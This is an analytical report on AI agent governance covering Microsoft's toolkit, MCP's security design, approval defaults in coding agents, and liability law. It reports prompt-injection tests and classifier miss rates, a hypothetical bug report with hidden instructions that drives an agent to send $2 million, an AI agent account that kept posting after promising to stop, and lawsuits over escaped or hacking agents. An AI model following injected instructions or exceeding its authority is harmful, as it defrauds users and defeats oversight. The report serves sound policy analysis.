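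The project's documents are also inconsistent with one another. A new agent starts with 500 points in the specification, while a sponsored one starts with 600 in the guide. An agent with 450 points is probationary in the guide and standard in Tutorial 17. The documents differ more on decay, the points an agent loses through inactivity. In the guide, an agent loses nothing for the first week and then two points a day. In an example in Tutorial 17, for a different component, it loses two points an hour. Over an idle three-day weekend, the invoice agent would lose nothing under the guide's rule, but under the tutorial's it would lose 144 points and drop to 456, too low to write data even with the moderate thresholds.

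The rules for suspension differ too. Under the guide, an anomaly triggers the kill switch, and a person has to reinstate the agent. The monitor in Tutorial 17 quarantines an agent after, for instance, ten attempts to use permissions it doesn't have, but releases it automatically after 15 minutes unless the deployer changes the setting. So whether a person reviews a suspended agent before it resumes work may depend on which component the developer used.

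Microsoft's openness helps here because anyone can read the documents and find these contradictions, whereas a closed product could contain them without its customers knowing. A company can set its own values without asking permission, but it has to notice the contradictions first. Siddique observed in the announcement that "Optional security tends to go unadopted", and the same is probably true of optional settings.

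### Compliance grades

One of the toolkit's packages automatically grades a deployer's compliance. The announcement says this package maps controls to the EU AI Act, to HIPAA (the American health privacy law) and to SOC 2, an auditing framework for companies that handle other firms' data. Microsoft's *Tutorial 18 — Compliance Verification & Attestation* describes coverage grades, cryptographically signed records and reports for auditors, and says this turns governance "from a claim into evidence".

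The signed record does not by itself establish compliance with the law. Its coverage grade shows how much of a list has matching controls, and the tutorial uses OWASP's list, which is not a law. The signature can show that nobody has altered the record since the software produced it, but not that the software's assessment was correct. Some legal questions also depend on facts the software cannot observe, such as the agent's purpose, which somebody has to specify. An agent that pays invoices and an agent that screens job applicants could run identical controls and earn the same grade, yet European law generally treats only the second as high-risk.

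Microsoft wrote both the controls and the test used to grade them. The test is much more useful for finding gaps before an audit than for replacing one. If a regulator rejects the grade, the deployer faces the consequences, because the MIT licence disclaims all liability.

The law can also change after Microsoft has written the mapping. In its announcement, Microsoft wrote that the EU's high-risk obligations would take effect in August 2026 and that the Colorado AI Act would become enforceable in June. Most of those EU obligations now apply only from December 2027. Colorado had already postponed its law once, from February, before the announcement. The documentation menu on Microsoft's *Changelog* page includes a checklist for the EU Act but no entry for Colorado.

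A postponement doesn't make the mapping wrong about which controls the law requires, but a missing control that would have been a breach in August 2026 now need not be fixed until the following year. It is more dangerous for the mapping to omit a duty that legislators have added, because the company then keeps its good grade while breaking the law. Rubinlake advises companies to pin exact versions of the toolkit, since new releases can still break existing set-ups. That is sensible engineering advice, but a company that follows it also keeps the pinned version's mapping when the law changes.

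### The right to copy and the right to decide

Rubinlake counts about 1,105 forks of the toolkit on GitHub. A fork is a copy that its owner can develop freely without changing the version that other companies install.

The maintainers, who can merge changes, have authority over that version. Microsoft alone maintains the core packages, under a governance file added to its docs for the project in spring 2026. Outsiders need a maintainer's explicit approval before submitting a change to the core, and the project lead must approve every new maintainer. The accompanying list of maintainers listed only Siddique.

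There is a good argument for strictly controlling changes to the toolkit. Microsoft's *Contributing to Agent Governance Toolkit* explains that two outside changes once merged automatically, without a maintainer's review, and brought back a security flaw that the company had fixed days earlier. AI code reviewers had missed it. Changes to any file now need approval from a team in Microsoft's GitHub organisation, and a bot's approval doesn't count. Some group has to hold this power if the software is to be safe, but Microsoft doesn't have to choose the group's members.

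Moving the toolkit to a foundation, as promised, was supposed to deal with this. Siddique offered it to the LF AI & Data Foundation on 20 April (*Proposal*, 2026) and to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) six days later (*Propose Agent Governance Toolkit for Sandbox stage*, 2026). OpenSSF's checklist for new projects calls for at least three maintainers from two or more organisations. A reviewer called the submission "a bit misleading", partly because it presented contributors as maintainers. Siddique agreed and corrected the list to three people, all from Microsoft. Later in May he changed it to six maintainers from four organisations. The reviewer also asked about a third proposal, to the Agentic AI Foundation, and pointed out that only one foundation can take the project. According to Rubinlake, the toolkit had still not moved to a foundation as of September 2026, and one person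 was still doing most of the work.

The OpenSSF discussion also contains an example of the problem the toolkit is meant to solve. An account that had been giving advice on how to get the proposal accepted turned out to belong to an AI agent. After a participant told it to go away, the account apologized and promised to stop, but then posted a note in French recommending that it not reply. Its final message said that its access to the discussion was now restricted, which is a containment measure.

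Microsoft would still have influence over the toolkit after a move to a foundation. The company is a platinum member of the Agentic AI Foundation, and Gooding expected it to steer the transfer. But Amazon, Google and OpenAI are also platinum members, and rivals of that size can object to a default more effectively than an individual contributor can. The most important change would be to give people outside Microsoft the authority to merge changes to the core packages and appoint their own successors. The six-person list may be a step toward that, if the new maintainers have this authority in practice.

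Until then, a dissatisfied company's remedy is to fork the code. This works well for a company that only wants different thresholds for its own agents, though it can usually change those by editing a configuration file. A full fork is more expensive, because the company has to write its own security fixes and loses Microsoft's signed releases. Forking also works badly for the trust score, which Microsoft designed partly so that agents from different organisations could decide whether to deal with one another. If one company's fork calls an agent "trusted" at 600 and everyone else's software requires 700, other organisations may reject the fork's agents. The right to change the scale therefore becomes less useful as more companies adopt Microsoft's version.

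Microsoft also has commercial reasons to stay at the centre. Its spring roadmap includes a managed agent governance service on Azure, its cloud platform, among the long-term plans. In May Siddique (2026) presented the toolkit and Microsoft's Agent Framework together as a complete stack for running agents. The documentation includes guides for Amazon's and Google's clouds, so nobody has to use Azure. But if Microsoft launches the managed service, companies that rent it would depend on Microsoft to run the controls as well as write them. The licence to copy the code would help them little until they had learned to operate it.

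## The Model Context Protocol and the risks of a shared design

Anthropic transferred the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to tools and data, to a foundation in December 2025, about a year after releasing it. Microsoft has promised to move its toolkit to a foundation too. MCP carries an agent's requests without evaluating them, so it is not itself an agent control. But its designers decided which safety checks the connection performs and which each application has to supply, and everyone who builds on MCP inherits those decisions.

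### How it connects agents to tools

Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connection for every pairing of a model with an outside system. As @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* ("MCP is no longer anything special") explains, n models and m systems needed n × m connections. With a common protocol, each model and system only has to support the protocol, which ideally reduces the number to n + m. For five models and 40 systems, that means 45 protocol implementations instead of 200 separate connections.

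The owner of a system writes an MCP server, a program that lists the tools it offers and carries out requests to use them. In the invoice example, one server might offer a tool for looking up purchase orders, and the bank's server might offer one for making payments. The invoicing application gives the model a list of these tools. When the model picks one, the application sends the request to the server that offers it and passes the answer back to the model. A server can run on the agent's machine or anywhere on the internet.

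### How rivals came to share it

A company that writes one MCP server can reach every compatible agent, so rival AI developers had a reason to support the protocol even though Anthropic invented it. @IT's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, a report of a talk by the protocol's co-creator David Soria Parra, recounts that the models of 2024 could use MCP for little more than demonstrations. Its first serious use was in coding agents in 2025, and office work followed. In September 2026 OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba launched agent platforms within two weeks of one another, and according to AI Central's *Ungovernable By Definition* all three use MCP. Apart from MCP, Huawei's platform, which runs on the company's own processors, shares almost nothing with OpenAI's.

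On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) names Block and OpenAI as co-founders, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. The Stack reports that these eight companies each paid $350,000 for "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". The foundation had 305 member organisations by 22 October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 2,500 individual contributors in *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026). Soria Parra, who works at Anthropic, is still a lead maintainer.

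The adoption figures come mostly from organisations that promote MCP. Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* ("MCP servers can now give Claude their own instructions for use") notes that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's latest figures. The steepest growth rate, reported in the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), may reflect a small starting base.

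| Date | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | More than 10,000 active public servers | Anthropic |
| Early 2026 | 97 million downloads a month of the development kits | AI Central |
| First quarter of 2026 | More than 1.2 billion tool calls a month through Claude | @IT |
| July 2026 | Nearly 500 million downloads a month | @IT |
| August 2026 | Tool calls by ChatGPT users at 98 times their January level | Agentic AI Foundation |
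| November 2026 | More than 700 million downloads a month | Diario TI, citing Anthropic |

Download counts overstate the number of users because automated systems often download the same software again when they rebuild an application. The tool calls are better evidence that people depend on MCP.

### What the design leaves to applications

The June 2025 version of MCP's specification tells developers to get the user's consent before an agent calls a tool, but adds that the protocol cannot enforce this. Developers also have to decide which servers to trust, and to check the settings their application uses to start a server on the same machine.

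A July 2026 revision moved another job, keeping track of sessions, from MCP to the applications. The change lets any of a company's servers answer any request. @IT points out that the session information still exists, but the application now has to manage it. For example, a rule against sending payments to account numbers that arrived by email that morning works only if the application or the runtime keeps a record of the email.

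The same revision improved authorisation. For example, it labels each request with the tool's name, so a company can block a call before it reaches the server. But in September Soria Parra still listed authorisation, including how to establish which user an agent is acting for, among the main tasks for the next twelve months.

MCP has also gained a feature called Elicitation, which lets a server pause and ask the user before it spends money or deletes data, if the server's developer chooses to use it. Another new feature, skills, lets a server give Claude written instructions for using its tools. Diario TI observes that this gives the server's supplier some influence over Claude's work, and that Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how anyone reviews the instructions.

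Some of this division is sensible. The protocol's designers can't know which payments a particular company considers normal, and a small core is easier to adopt. Other vendors fill some of the gaps, as Microsoft does with the security layer for MCP in its Agent Governance Toolkit. But the division still requires thousands of developers to take the same precautions separately, and some won't.

### An exposure that products inherited

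In spring 2026 OX Security, which sells security software, disclosed an exposure in the official MCP development kits. According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, the exposure affected the kits for every supported programming language and could let attackers run commands on machines running software built on them.

OX ran commands on six live platforms and listed vulnerabilities in ten named products, including LiteLLM, DocsGPT and the coding tool Windsurf. The list showed patches for only three of the ten. These findings are more informative than OX's biggest numbers, because the 150 million downloads measure how widely the software has spread and the 200,000 vulnerable installations are an upper estimate.

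OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to fix the problem at its source, but Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". By OX's account, Anthropic also said the design was a secure default and that checking inputs was the developer's job. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that this longer explanation is OX's wording and that "expected" is the only word Anthropic gave on the record.

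Anthropic's position has a reasonable defence. This part of the kits exists to start programs, and only the application's developer knows which settings come from a trustworthy source. OX proposed that the kits run only commands from an approved list, or start only servers declared in advance. That could break legitimate servers, and it wouldn't give complete protection. One of the ten products OX listed already had an approved list, and the researchers got around it.

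Still, Anthropic could have reduced the risk more easily than anyone else. A change to the kits would reach every developer who updates, while Anthropic's approach relies on each developer to implement the same precaution correctly. OX showed that several well-known projects had failed to do so. A strict default that developers could switch off would probably have been better than the present one. The consultancy Thoughtworks concludes more broadly that companies cannot govern their AI systems independently when the security layer depends on an AI vendor's design choices.

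MCP had belonged to the foundation for months by then, but OX took its case to Anthropic, which turned it down.

### Why an early design can persist

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, analysed products that become more valuable to each user as more people use them, as telephones do. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled how this can decide a contest between two technologies. Users arrive one at a time, and each considers both a technology's own merits and the number of people already using it. Someone who thinks technology B is better by an amount *d* will still choose technology A if

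*r* × (users of A − users of B) > *d*

where *r* is the value that each existing user adds.

Suppose a safer rival to MCP would be worth $50,000 more to a company on its merits, and each server the company can connect to is worth $10. The rival has no servers yet, while MCP has 10,000, worth $100,000 in total. So the company chooses MCP and adds a server of its own, which slightly widens the gap for the next company. In Arthur's model, a technology can gain its early lead by luck and win even if another would have served people better in the long run.

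To leave MCP, a company that already uses it would also have to rewrite its connections. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, showed that firms can stay with an old standard even when all would prefer to switch together, because no firm is sure the others would follow.

Economists disagree about how often this happens. The classic example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, presented it as an inferior layout that survived because typists had learned it. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that the evidence favoring the rival Dvorak layout was poor.

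The exposure OX found fits the lock-in account fairly well. Jaiswal (2026) writes in *MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP's designers originally had in mind a single application communicating with a program on the same machine. The exposure arises in that local mode, which developers kept using in products the designers had not foreseen.

But MCP doesn't lock in its users, because it is free and developers can support a second protocol alongside it. The July 2026 revision also replaced basic parts of the design and added a policy for retiring old features, so the maintainers can make big changes when they want to. Fast-growing traffic gave them a strong reason to make these changes. They have less reason to fix a weakness that mostly harms other companies.

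### When one failure reaches everyone

Suppose 100 firms each have their own control, and each control has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. On average, one control fails each year. The chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about 1 in 13 million.

If all 100 firms share one control with the same 1% chance of failure, the average is still one failure a year. But now it consists of 99 quiet years and one year in which all 100 firms fail together. A vendor with more money and expertise might make the shared control five times more reliable:

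| | 100 separate controls, 1% each | One shared control, 1% | One shared control, 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms failing in an average year | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that no firm fails in a year | 37% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Chance that ten or more fail in a year | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| Chance that all 100 fail in a year | practically zero | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |

With the better control, each firm can expect a failure every 500 years instead of every 100. But a failure still hits all 100 firms, so a year with ten or more failures is about 26,000 times more likely than with separate controls.

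Whether this is a good trade depends on how damage grows with the number of firms that fail together. If 100 failures do 100 times as much damage as one, the more reliable shared control is clearly preferable. But firms that fail together compete for the same repair specialists, and their customers can't switch to a competitor that still works. If the damage grows with the square of the number of failing firms, the shared control does about ten times more harm on average than the separate ones, even at a 0.2% failure rate. It would have to be about 50 times more reliable than a separate control to do no more harm. Individual firms have little reason to consider this, because each one lowers its own risk by joining.

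The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 closely resembled a failure in a shared design. CrowdStrike's Falcon software protects Windows computers from attack and runs deep inside the operating system. The company sent out a faulty update to the data that Falcon uses to detect threats, and the computers that loaded it crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new detection rules called for 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines still needed repair by hand.

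Weston, a Microsoft vice president, estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The disruption was out of proportion to that share because airlines, banks and hospitals relied on Falcon. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion.

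Some customers had stayed on an older version of Falcon as a precaution. Their setting did not cover detection data, so they got the faulty update anyway. CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers a say in when to install them. Staging can limit how many machines a fault reaches, which greater reliability does not do, because a fault that crashes the first 5% of machines can be stopped before it reaches the rest.

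MCP can't fail in quite the same way. Each application has its own copy of the development kit, and the application's developers decide when to update it, so nobody can break or repair every copy in an hour. An attacker who learns of a shared weakness can attack one product after another.

A common design also has large benefits. OX would probably not have examined 100 private connectors one by one, and similar mistakes in them might have gone unnoticed for years. The maintainers had to design the July improvements to authorisation only once. Because any compatible agent can use the same servers, the company with the invoice agent can change its model vendor without rebuilding its connection to the bank. MCP therefore reduces lock-in to a model vendor, though it creates some lock-in to MCP itself. A company can keep these benefits and limit the shared risk by adding a control from a different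 source, such as running MCP services inside a sandbox, as OX recommends.

### A foundation or a legal right of access

Putting MCP under a foundation gives Anthropic's rivals a say in its design, and the same move would give Microsoft's rivals a say in the toolkit. But the foundation has little power over the companies that use MCP. AI Central argues that the protocol's creators have no authority over its adopters because they let anyone adopt it freely, without certification or other conditions. The foundation can publish a safer kit, but it can't make Windsurf's developers install it. People harmed by agents also have no vote in the foundation, whose largest funders sell agents or the services that agents run on.

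Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a legal remedy, mandated interoperability. His draft law, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), came out on 29 June. It covers online platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States and would work as follows:

- The platform must maintain an interface through which a user's chosen agent can act on the same terms as the user. If the platform offers its own agent, competing agents must get equivalent access.
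- The agent's provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The agent must protect the user's data, keep records and never benefit itself at the user's expense.
- The platform can refuse an agent on security grounds, but it must publish its security standards, report each refusal to the FTC and allow 14 days for a fix. The provider can appeal to the FTC.

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) gives the example of an Amazon customer who, under Warner's draft, could send her own agent to shop there. If she used Amazon's Alexa instead, Alexa would have to act in her interests rather than Amazon's. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, compares the draft with two American precedents. In 1968 regulators made telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices to the network, and later rules let people keep their number when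 they switched phone companies. She also warns that the European Union has struggled to enforce similar duties against Meta and against Apple, which controls the permissions that iPhone apps can request.

The draft would make it easier to leave a platform's own agent, but it could entrench MCP. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 180 days to identify open protocols for connecting agents, and would write model standards only where no such protocols exist. MCP would be an obvious candidate because it is public, free and already widespread. Federal endorsement would give companies another reason to choose it, but the draft does not require NIST to test a protocol's security before endorsing it.

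The provisions on private certifiers also have a weakness. A certified agent would be presumed to comply with its duties. The draft excludes any certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, but one that gets 20% from each of the five largest would qualify. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that compulsory access might give attackers more ways into a platform, and that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. Warner formally introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

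Neither remedy would have settled the dispute over OX's findings. The foundation's maintainers could change the kits at any time, but nobody can require them to. Under Warner's draft, a provider that ignored OX's warning and exposed its users' data could face a fine that counts each affected user as a separate violation. That would put pressure on the developers whom Anthropic reportedly considers responsible, while the protocol's maintainers would owe nothing. With a modest addition, either remedy could require maintainers of widely used protocols to answer serious security reports in public and give their reasons, which would have required more than Anthropic's one-word answer to OX.

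## Approval settings, contracts and liability

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex reads files, writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. As with MCP, the vendor decides which safety checks are built in. The most important check for a coding agent is asking a person for approval before it acts. The vendor can change this default in an update, but under its standard contract the customer bears nearly all of the loss if the agent causes serious damage.

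### From asking every time to never asking

The settings differ mainly in who judges an action before the agent carries it out:

| Setting | Who judges each action |
|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user, at a prompt |
| Allow rules | The user, in advance, by listing commands that need no prompt |
| Auto mode (Claude Code), Auto-review (Codex) | An automated reviewer |
| bypassPermissions (Claude Code), Full Access (Codex) | Nobody |

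Claude Code used to start in manual approval. On 7 August, Anthropic gave a week's notice in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode instead. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on those plans.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (an AI model that separates safe actions from risky ones) checks each action. It is meant to block anything irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. If an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

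Users can switch modes with a keystroke, and those who had already set a default kept it. An administrator can set one mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, which Anthropic said would give their administrators time to review the change, though it planned to switch them later. Enterprise customers are the most likely to have a security team, yet they got more warning than a five-person firm on the Team plan, which got a week.

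Anthropic also changed the effect of users' own rules. Many users had allowed the agent to run any Python command without asking, which in practice lets it do almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules because they would let commands skip the classifier. This probably improves safety, but it means a vendor can override a user's written policy as well as the default.

### How often people let agents act alone

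Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives detailed data on how people used these settings in late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. The later figures come from the company's August announcement.

| Finding | Period | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Newer users (under 50 sessions) approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025 |
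| Users with 750 sessions do so in over 40% | Same | Same |
| 73% of tool calls appear to have a human involved in some way | Same | About 998,000 calls through Anthropic's public interface for developers |
| 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode | Mid-2026 | Claude Code users, number not given |
| Users approve 97% of permission prompts | Mid-2026 | Claude Code users, number not given |

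Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That is a sensible way to supervise code, which a developer can usually restore, but it works less well for payments, because the money may be gone before the user interrupts.

The data is also limited to one vendor's customers, and nearly half the tool calls involved software engineering. Claude itself classified whether a human was involved, and it had no access to any review outside the conversation.

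Most other vendors disclose less. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 agents. It found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 and no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Claude Code and Codex were two of the four, so this section's examples are among the better-documented products.

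### Whether the new default is safer

Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that manual approval doesn't work. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and, partway through, put a clearly dangerous command in one of the permission prompts. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

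The gap is too large to dismiss, but the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer protecting her company's customer database would presumably read more carefully. The experiment also doesn't show how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, which matters because users who find a control annoying tend to switch it off. The developer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts make people careless, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

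Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference could partly reflect who uses which setting.

Although the prompt injection results look the most impressive, they provide the least evidence about auto mode. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with no approval checks. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the models' training, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. OpenAI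 had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

A test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, is more informative about the classifier. It used synthetic attacks designed to be difficult. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

On this evidence, auto mode is probably a better default than manual approval for ordinary coding. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, but the default applies to every new session, and the vendor can't know which sessions will involve one.

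### Who is "solely responsible"

*It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a 9 November analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright, warns that the updated Commercial Terms of "one of the biggest builders" make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The name "Commercial Terms" matches Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, but the version online on 23 November doesn't contain the phrase "solely responsible". That version makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for evaluating whether the model's outputs suit its purpose, including where human review is appropriate.

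Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, the customer is "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". The same wording was already in the November 2023 version. OpenAI has since introduced a newer agreement for business customers, so the old wording may not bind all of them.

OpenAI's more important change concerns agents. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users of its "agentic features" responsible for the actions that agents take on their behalf, including purchases and payments, and require them to provide oversight appropriate to the task. The clause doesn't mention Codex by name. It also omits the word "solely", whereas a separate clause makes users "solely responsible" for actions they take through apps connected to ChatGPT.

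Other companies have gone further. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that in March Meta made users of Moltbook, its social network for AI agents, solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* quotes JPMorgan Chase's terms, which hold the user responsible even if an agent "exceeds the authority you gave it".

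The cap on damages matters more than the word "solely". Anthropic caps its total liability to a business customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whether the claim is for breach of contract, negligence or a defective product. OpenAI's Business Terms have a similar cap, with an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. According to Reworked, caps of this size are typical of the major providers.

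Anthropic's contract leaves the customer to decide where people should review the agent's work. According to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy has also required human oversight of high-impact decisions about individuals since 12 November. But clicking through approval prompts is a poor way to supervise an agent. Anthropic changed the default because its own experiment found that people who do this catch about one dangerous command in seven. A customer can meet the duty in better ways, such as reviewing a whole batch of payments once a day, but it has to design them itself.

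### A payment of $2 million

Suppose a company pays a vendor $60,000 a year for a coding agent that maintains the company's invoicing software. A developer gives the agent the live bank credentials so it can test payments. A fraudster then submits a bug report containing hidden instructions. The classifier fails to block the resulting command, and the agent sends $2 million to the fraudster, who withdraws the money.

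With liability capped at a year's fees, the company can recover at most $60,000 from the vendor, or 3% of the loss. It bears the other $1.94 million unless it has insurance.

The company may not even get the $60,000. Anthropic supplies its services "as is", so the company would first have to show that Anthropic had broken some duty. The terms also exclude indirect losses, and the parties could dispute whether a stolen payment is one. If the agent was a beta product, the maximum falls to $1,000 under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*.

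The cap also weakens the vendor's financial reason to be careful. If a stricter default setting halved the yearly chance of such a payment, from 1% to 0.5%, it would save the company an average of $9,700 a year but the vendor at most $300. If the setting also led one customer in 200 to leave, the vendor would lose an average of $300 per customer in fees and gain nothing overall. The vendor may well care more about its reputation than about the $300, but a loss would damage that reputation only if customers heard about it and connected it to the default.

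The cap binds only the parties to the contract, so it doesn't limit claims by outsiders. If the agent had damaged another company's systems, that company could sue the vendor for the full amount. The vendor might then pass the claim on to the customer. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer must cover third-party claims related to the data it provided or to its breaches of the usage policy, and the cap doesn't apply to this obligation. Anthropic also covers its customers without a cap, but only for claims about intellectual property.

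### How existing law treats the loss

The company can't blame the agent for the payment. The law firm Dickinson Wright explains that the standard American summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the payment counts as the company's own act. Calling the software an agent in the legal sense would hardly help, because a company that gives an AI agent the appearance of authority may be held to the agent's actions even when the agent oversteps its instructions, as another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), notes.

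The bank is unlikely to pay either. American rules on commercial transfers generally let a bank treat a payment order as the customer's if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure in good faith, and this order came with genuine credentials.

If the agent had ordered $2 million worth of goods instead, the company would probably have to pay for them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognises contracts made by software even if no human reviewed them. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It lets individuals, but not companies, undo some mistakes if the other side's system gave them no chance to correct an error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) therefore advises providers to build in such a chance.

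The company's remaining option is to claim that the vendor was negligent in shipping a classifier that missed an obvious theft. Besides the cap on the vendor's liability, it would face a rule in most American states that limits negligence claims for purely financial loss, particularly between parties who have a contract, because courts expect them to have settled such risks there. California law, which governs Anthropic's American contracts, doesn't let a company cap its liability for wilful injury, but missing an attack is far from wilful injury.

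Product liability is stricter because the injured person has to show that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let such claims proceed against a chatbot company. But product liability mainly covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself, so it would probably not cover the $2 million either.

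The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. The maker remains liable for defects introduced by its later updates, and it cannot exclude or cap this liability by contract. These rules directly address the vendor's power over the approval setting. But only natural persons can claim compensation, which covers injury, property damage and the loss of data not used professionally. A hobbyist whose coding agent deleted her family photos after a faulty update might have a claim, but the company that lost $2 million would not.

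People outside the contract have somewhat better prospects when they sue a vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software had screened him for employers, and a federal court in California let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent and could be liable for discrimination. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the company's escaped agents. OpenAI is contesting the suit.

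### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hacking laws are hard to apply to AI agents because most of these laws require intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, but a company whose agent breaks into one unprompted may not have known about the break-in.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to close this gap on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the AI Agent Accountability Act would make three main changes:

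- An operator (the deployer, in this report's terms) would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage.
- A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards.
- The federal and state attorneys general could go to court to stop either of them.

The bill would have mattered most to Hugging Face. Under it, a victim would need to show only that OpenAI had reason to know what its agents could do and lacked reasonable safeguards. The victim would no longer need to show that OpenAI intended the attack.

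The bill probably wouldn't apply to the $2 million payment, because the agent used credentials that the company had given it and didn't hack anything. If the agent had instead found another customer's password and emptied that customer's account, the bill might apply to both the company and the vendor.

Much would depend on the meaning of "reasonable safeguards", which courts might take from the defaults that vendors have already chosen.

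The bill's chances are uncertain. Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it, and Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal on 9 November. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley disagrees with much of his party and the White House on this issue. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

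### Whether responsibility should follow control

Hawley argues for the bill on the grounds that agents are products, and that makers who expect to pay for the damage will "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents. A broader argument, which also covers losses like the $2 million, is that whoever controls a risk should pay for the harm it causes.

Its first premise is that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. This is a standard idea in law and economics, and it is sound as long as that party can be identified.

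The second premise is that the vendor controls the most important protections. This is largely true of the model, the classifier and the default. Anthropic can improve its classifier for every customer at once, while a customer can only adjust its own settings, for example by adding rules about actions the classifier must never allow. Anthropic's terms also forbid customers from reverse engineering the service, which limits how thoroughly they can examine it.

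The third premise, that customers keep the vendor's default, is weaker. Many users turned off manual approval when it was the default, which suggests that users who find a strict default tedious will change it. This doesn't show that they would tighten a lenient default, and a small company that has never heard of auto mode is unlikely to turn it off.

The fourth premise is that the vendor now avoids paying for the damage its choices cause. This is true of its own customers' losses, because the cap limits what it owes them. If all four premises held, the vendor should pay for most of the damage.

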